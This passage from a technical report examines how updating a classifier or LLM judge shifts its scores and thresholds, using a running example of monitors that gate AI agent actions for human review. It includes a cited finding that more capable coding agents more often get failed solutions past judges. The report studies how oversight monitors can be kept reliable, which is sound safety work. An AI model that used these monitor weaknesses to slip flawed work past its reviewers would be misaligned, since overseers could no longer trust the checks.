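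The table shows the threshold at which each model reached a given false-alarm rate.

| Gating model | 1% false alarms | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.715 | 0.640 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.350 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.370 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.100 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.060 |

For a 2% false-alarm rate, the thresholds ranged from 0.205 to 0.725, a factor of 3.5. Every other model's 2% threshold was above Gemma 3 270M's 1% threshold, so using one of them on Gemma 3 270M would keep the assistant silent at many moments that needed a hint. In the worst case, Gemma 3 270M lost 28 points of F1. Using Gemma 3 270M's threshold of 0.205 on any of the first four models would cause too many interruptions, with a false-alarm rate above 10%.

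A calibration map for each model would give a score of 0.30 the same meaning for every model, but it would not make these thresholds equal, because the threshold for 2% false alarms also depends on how each model spreads its probabilities over the moments that need no hint. Good ranking does not ensure good calibration either. RoBERTa-large ranked the moments best of the six models but had the worst calibration error, at 0.30, compared with 0.04 for Gemma 3 1B. The six models were trained separately, so swapping one for another is a bigger change than most version updates.

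### Scores that a model states in words

These results don't show how an update affects a risk score that a model writes out, such as "risk: 20 out of 100". The probes and gating models compute scores that can take almost any value, so a small shift usually moves only a small share of cases across the threshold. A probe also stays fixed when the model under it is updated, but updating a model that writes its own scores can change both how it judges an action and which numbers it tends to write.

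Stated scores cluster on a few values, as described earlier, but the clustering differs between models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. The most common value was 90 for two models, 95 for two and 100 for two. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found at most 12 distinct values when models stated their confidence in text-classification tasks, but at least 630 when the score also used the probabilities the model gave to the possible digits.

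When a model uses only a few distinct scores, an update might change no decisions or a large share of them at once. Suppose a model gives 80% of harmless actions a risk score of 5, 19% a score of 10 and 1% a score of 80. Thresholds of 15 and 50 both stop 1% of these actions. If the updated model gives a 20 wherever the old one gave a 10, the threshold of 15 stops 20% of harmless actions, while the threshold of 50 still stops 1%. A bell curve fitted to the mean and standard deviation of the scores would describe neither result well.

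Re-setting the threshold may not restore the target false-positive rate either. If the updated model gives 80% of harmless actions a score of 5, 19.8% a 20 and 0.2% an 80, the only false-positive rates available are 0%, 0.2%, 20% and 100%. An operator who wants 1% has to accept 0.2%, and probably a higher miss rate, or get a finer-grained score from the same model. Scores written by language-model judges have the same problem.

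## When can a new model's scores be mapped back to the old scale?

Resetting a threshold after a model update restores only one error rate at one gate. An office that uses several thresholds, adds up expected losses or compares scores across quarters needs a map from each new score to the score the old model would have given. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, worked out when such a map can exist and tested the idea on language models that grade research proposals.

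### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang write the score that version v of a model gives to a case x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) is the model's assessment of the case on several criteria, such as the soundness and novelty of a proposal. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, b_v is a constant, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new b_v moves the origin of the scale, and new weights can change the order of the cases. A flatter g_v lowers the resolution, so different cases get nearly the same score.

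In this invented example, the office's scorer rates each action from 0 to 1 on the possible loss and on how unfamiliar the recipient is. The old version averages the two ratings, and the last three columns each show a possible update.

| Action | Possible loss | Unfamiliar recipient | Old score | Origin moves | Order changes | Resolution falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email meeting notes to the team | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
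| Pay a regular supplier €9,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Send a price list to a new customer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Pay €800 to a new account | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Email the payroll file to an outside address | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.60 on the old scores stops the last two actions. When the origin moves, every score falls by 0.10. Adding 0.10 to each new score restores the old scale. Alternatively, lowering the threshold to 0.50 stops the same two actions.

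The order changes when the weights go from 0.5 each to 0.9 for the possible loss and 0.1 for the recipient. The supplier payment now scores higher than the payment to a new account. An increasing map keeps them in that order, so no threshold can stop the last two actions without also stopping the supplier payment. The supplier payment also scores higher than the price list now, but this doesn't affect the gate because both scored below the old threshold. A gate with one threshold can therefore work without a full map, as long as every action it used to stop still scores higher than every action it used to allow.

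When the resolution falls, four actions whose old scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 all score 0.40, so any map back to the old scale must give them the same value. In the formula, g_v is strictly increasing, so scores with enough decimal places would still distinguish the actions, but a model that writes its score with only a few digits rounds the differences away.

The formula also shows when a map exists. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number c, the old score determines the total and therefore the new score:

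new score = g_new(c·(g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new).

This function is increasing, so its inverse turns new scores back into old ones. If the weights are not proportional, some cases with equal old scores have different new scores. For example, a €20,000 payment to a regular supplier, rated 0.9 and 0.1, has the same old score as the price list, 0.50, but the new weights give the payment 0.82 and the price list 0.26. If the price list went to a slightly less familiar customer, the old version would rank it above the payment and the new version would rank it far below, so no increasing map could turn the new scores back into the old ones.

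The model assumes that both versions assess each case the same way and differ only in how they combine the assessments. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the reasons the two versions gave for their scores, though no person checked its classifications. Among proposals whose score changed by at least one point, the reasons were substantively the same for 46% with one pair of models and for 19% and 16% with two others. New versions therefore often seem to base their scores on different defects, and remapping a single number cannot correct for that.

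### Three updates of open models

For the main experiment, Zhang and Yang used 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had already rated soundness. Forty-eight of them served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 chosen without regard to quality. Higher scores mean better proposals, so a lenient update raises scores. Zhang and Yang kept the proposals, prompts and exact model weights fixed, and expressed changes in the average score in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

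| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on the anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Change on other proposals | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
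| Rank agreement, old with itself / new with itself | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.76 |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of cases in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The rows for a version's agreement with itself come from scoring every proposal twice, and they show that much of the reordering between versions is noise. For Qwen, the versions agree with each other only slightly less than each agrees with itself.

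Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update mainly as a change of origin and the Gemma update as a change of order, partly because the new Gemma version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they rated highest. That pattern alone doesn't prove reordering, since stretching the scale around its middle would also lower the scores of weak cases and raise those of strong ones. The rank agreement of 0.51 is better evidence. Reordering can also be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models, so mapping its scores back to Gemma 3's would have made them agree less with the reviewers.

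The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so the problem was lost resolution rather than leniency. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound from flawed anchors better than the old version's lists did. Changing the sampling temperature made no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the spread of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. On 48 code-review cases, the new version's scores did not collapse, although they were 0.79 SD more lenient than the old version's. Operators therefore have to test a new version on their own kind of cases and with their own prompt.

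If a conference accepted the top 30% of proposals by score, the model update would replace 37% of the accepted set for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Another calculation in the paper implies 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral. Mistral's scores have so many ties that its top 30% depends heavily on how the analyst breaks them. Even without an update, scoring the proposals again with Qwen changed 24% to 29% of its accepted set.

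Maps fitted on anchors helped little. Zhang and Yang fitted several maps from old to new scores on 40 anchors and measured the average error on the other proposals. For Qwen, the error was 0.83 points with no map, 0.81 with the best map and 0.85 with an isotonic one. For Gemma, every map increased the error, from 1.01 points to at least 1.20. One reason was that Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors from 6 to 8, so they provided little information about the rest of the scale. A straight line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5, and applying it increased the average gap on the other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. For Qwen, a line fitted on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average gap. Even a line fitted on all the proposals barely reduced the variation in the gap from one proposal to the next.

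Giving both versions the same extracted facts about each proposal didn't make their scores agree either. The facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it more.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose that operators score a set of anchor cases with both versions before switching. About 24 anchors were enough when the new version was healthy, provided the set was designed to include both sound and flawed cases. When eight anchors were drawn at random, 62% of draws lacked the cases needed to compare sound cases with flawed ones. The operator asks three questions in order and stops at the first yes.

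| Question | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the resolution collapsed? | One score covers more than half the cases, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Withhold the new version |
| Has the order changed? | Rank agreement between the versions is lower than each version's agreement with itself | Rescore the old cases with the new version, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree at the pass mark on more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate on the anchors |

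The researchers set these thresholds after seeing part of the data, including Mistral's collapse. They then left out each update in turn and found that any disagreement threshold from 2% to 12% led to the same responses. The exact number therefore mattered little for these updates, but three updates are too few to show that it will work elsewhere. The 0.30 rule is unreliable near its cutoff. Mistral's gap was 0.24, and the rule raised the alarm in only about half of the resamples of the anchors. The share of identical scores, by contrast, was far from its limit.

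Two later tests on hosted models left the thresholds unchanged. GPT-5.5 scored the 48 anchors 0.45 SD more strictly than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of them passed under one version but not the other at the pass mark of 6. The gap between sound and flawed anchors stayed large, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD and the pass/fail disagreement was 33%. An isotonic map, fitted on the anchors to turn old scores into new ones, cut that disagreement to 19%. The researchers made this comparison after the planned one, based on the choice of the top 30%, had shown no benefit. A monotone map can't change that choice. The anchors probably understated the disagreement because half of them were designed to be either sound or flawed, and few such cases score near a pass mark.

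The second test replaced DeepSeek's "flash" model with its larger "pro" model. Scores became 0.42 SD more lenient and the two models disagreed on 16.7% of the anchors, so the audit again recommended calibration. Nobody tested whether calibration would have helped on further proposals.

Neither test applied the rule on order, which, read literally, would have ruled out calibration for GPT as well. Rank agreement between the two GPT versions was 0.85 on the anchors, while each version's agreement with itself was 0.89 and 0.92. Qwen, which the researchers treat as a case for calibration, also fails the rule in the first table. A new version will usually reorder cases somewhat more than repeated scoring does, so the rule needs a margin for how much reordering the operator can accept. For a gate, only swaps across the threshold should count toward that margin.

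### Essay grades and a pass mark

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how five model updates or replacements changed scores on a scale that people use for real decisions. Twelve language models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on the 0 to 1000 scale of the national school-leaving exam. The models' grades correlated about equally well with human grades, at 0.47 to 0.56, but their average grades differed by up to 219 points.

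| Change of model | Change in average grade | Agreement with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | worse |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | slightly worse |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | better |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | unclear |

All five shifts were far too large to be chance. They went in different directions, even within the Sonnet line, so an operator can't assume that newer models are stricter. Agreement also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only the grades would shift. Agreement here is a weighted kappa, which falls when a model's grades are too high or too low overall as well as when the ranking is poor. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so a shift may come from the serving software as well as the model.

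The simplest correction is a mean offset, which adds the average difference between human and model grades on a set of anchors. Nova Lite graded about 148 points below the human graders, so an essay it graded 480 would be corrected to 628 and pass at a mark of 600. Sunkavalli drew 100 anchors, fitted each correction to them and tested it on 400 other essays, then repeated this 200 times. The table's second column shows the typical error across all the models, and the last three show Nova Lite's mistakes at the pass mark as shares of all essays.

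| Correction | Typical error (points) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Straight line | 154 | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Matching by rank | 178 | 14% | 14% | 28% |

The offset removed most of the wrong fails but still left 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Adding a constant has the same effect as lowering the pass mark to about 452, and it doesn't change the order of the essays. The remaining errors come from essays that the model and the human graders rank differently, and some of those may be the human graders' mistakes. Matching by rank, which gives each model grade the human grade at the same position in the distribution, can fit a more complicated difference, but with 100 anchors it also fitted noise. Adding anchors reduced the typical error of the mean offset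 only slightly, from 167 points with 10 anchors to 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

A constant offset also fails if a model's strictness varies with quality. On two of four sets of English school essays, all 11 models were too generous to weak essays relative to strong ones. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one human grader's marks and measured the models against a second grader, so the first grader's mistakes could not create such a pattern. Asking for one overall grade instead of five separate ones also changed strictness by −0.79 to +0.41 SD, depending on the model. An offset fitted with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

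Offsets worked better for comparing groups of essays over time, because a group average needs only a correct offset, whereas a pass mark needs each essay to fall on the right side of it. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the same essays would have appeared to get 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced this false decline to nearly zero on average, with a typical error of about 7 points in any single deployment.

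Sunkavalli also tested whether the paired comparison of anchor scores described earlier could detect version changes. With 20 essays, it caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, took about 100 essays to catch 99% of the time. The number of essays needed therefore depends on the smallest shift that would matter. The study's original plan did not include the calibration and monitoring tests.

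### Other studies of replaced judges

Comparing only accuracy can hide changes that matter when mapping a new model's scores to the old scale. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had eight models judge which of two answers was better and tested successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. But a release that corrects 50 verdicts and makes 50 new errors has the same accuracy as its predecessor, even though 100 verdicts differ. The study had no scores or thresholds to map.

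Small average shifts can also hide large disagreements about single cases. In the Gemini update that Li used to test the betting monitor, average ratings of the wordiness of assistant answers rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the old and new ratings of the same answers had a correlation of only 0.46. Average ratings of the accuracy of summaries rose by 0.03, with a correlation of 0.91. A map could translate the accuracy ratings fairly well, but it could do little for the wordiness ratings beyond correcting the average.

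Human ratings can replace the old model's scores as the target. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) does this for scores of how successful a conversation was, because different judges' scores were not comparable with one another or with people's. It provides a fixed set of 32 conversations with human scores. Anyone who adopts a new judge uses it to score these conversations, then fits a transformation to the human scores, for example one that matches their mean and spread. To make the test of this method fair, the conversations were chosen without using the judge under test. Replacing a judge this way requires no scores from the old one, which may already be out of service.

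A judge can also become outdated while its weights stay the same, because the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Every judge did worse on answers from newer models. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the resulting judges did nearly as well on the old answers, or better. The parallel for a gate would be a classifier trained on an old agent's actions and then used on a better agent's.

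Anchors can't reveal this problem because they stay the same when the agent changes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured the effect on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using 250 programming tasks whose tests show whether each solution works. More capable agents were more likely to get a failed solution past the judges, even on the same tasks. Correcting the new agent's results with error rates measured on the old agent raised the error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

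An invented example shows how a correction can do this. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an old agent's correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, and the agent solves half its tasks. The judge then accepts 60% of the solutions. The new agent solves 55%, but its wrong solutions look more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. It therefore accepts 0.9 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 67.5% of all solutions. The raw scores suggest an improvement of 7.5 points, when the truth is 5. The usual correction subtracts the old false-acceptance rate and divides by the difference between the two old acceptance rates:

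(0.675 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.625.

The estimated improvement is now 12.5 points. The correction would have been exact if the judge's error rates had stayed the same. Because they changed, dividing by 0.60 enlarged the resulting error.

### What carries over to risk scores for actions

There is little direct evidence on risk scores. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) scored the same agent actions with two Claude models and looked for the threshold with the lowest total cost. With the smaller model, Haiku, the best threshold was 0, which sends every action to a person. With Sonnet, it was 10, so a few low-scoring actions could run without review. If Haiku's low scores contained no group of actions safe enough to run, a monotone map could not create one. The comparison is small, with one run per model, and the difference in ranking between the models may be no larger than the disagreement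 about which actions were dangerous.

The three kinds of version change apply to any score, including a risk score that a model writes out, but the mix of cases differs here. Many essays and proposals lie on each side of a pass mark, while only 1% of the office's actions are harmful. A random set of 48 anchors would usually contain no harmful actions, and without any it couldn't show whether the new version still detects harm or how its miss rate has changed.

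The audit's rules also need different thresholds for such a mix. In the previous section's example, an update raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.8%. The old and new gates would disagree on about 4% of randomly chosen actions, which is below the audit's 10% limit, but the clerk would see almost five times as many false alarms. The rule on identical scores, by contrast, is too strict. If a model gives most harmless actions a risk of 5 out of 100, more than half of a random sample gets the same score, and the audit would withhold a gate that works. Both rules make more sense when the operator applies them separately to harmful and harmless anchors and compares the new version with the old one.

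The audit also has to be large enough to measure the target error rates. By the earlier counts, showing a miss rate under 5% takes at least 59 harmful cases, and estimating a 1% false-positive rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 harmless ones. Together they require about 6,500 scores from the new version instead of 200. A small audit can catch a collapse like Mistral's or a shift like Sonnet 4.6's, but it can't confirm a strict operating point.

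The office has an easier task than a school in one respect. Mapping new scores to old ones requires only actions that both versions have scored, not labels. If the office keeps its logs, it can have the new version rescore all 180 actions that the old gate stopped, plus a larger sample of those just below the threshold. This concentrates the anchors where decisions change. But the map then reproduces the old model's decisions, including its 19 misses. The sample is also most likely to leave out harmful actions that the old model scored low, and the new version may differ most on those.

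Berlin's fixed scale of false-positive rates doesn't use the old scores. It needs only harmless cases and doesn't try to reproduce the old ranking, so it works even if the order of cases has changed. Berlin points out that a detector that had stopped catching fraud at strict thresholds would still fit the scale, so a team has to compare the two releases' detection rates separately. The office would again need harmful actions with trusted labels to make that comparison.
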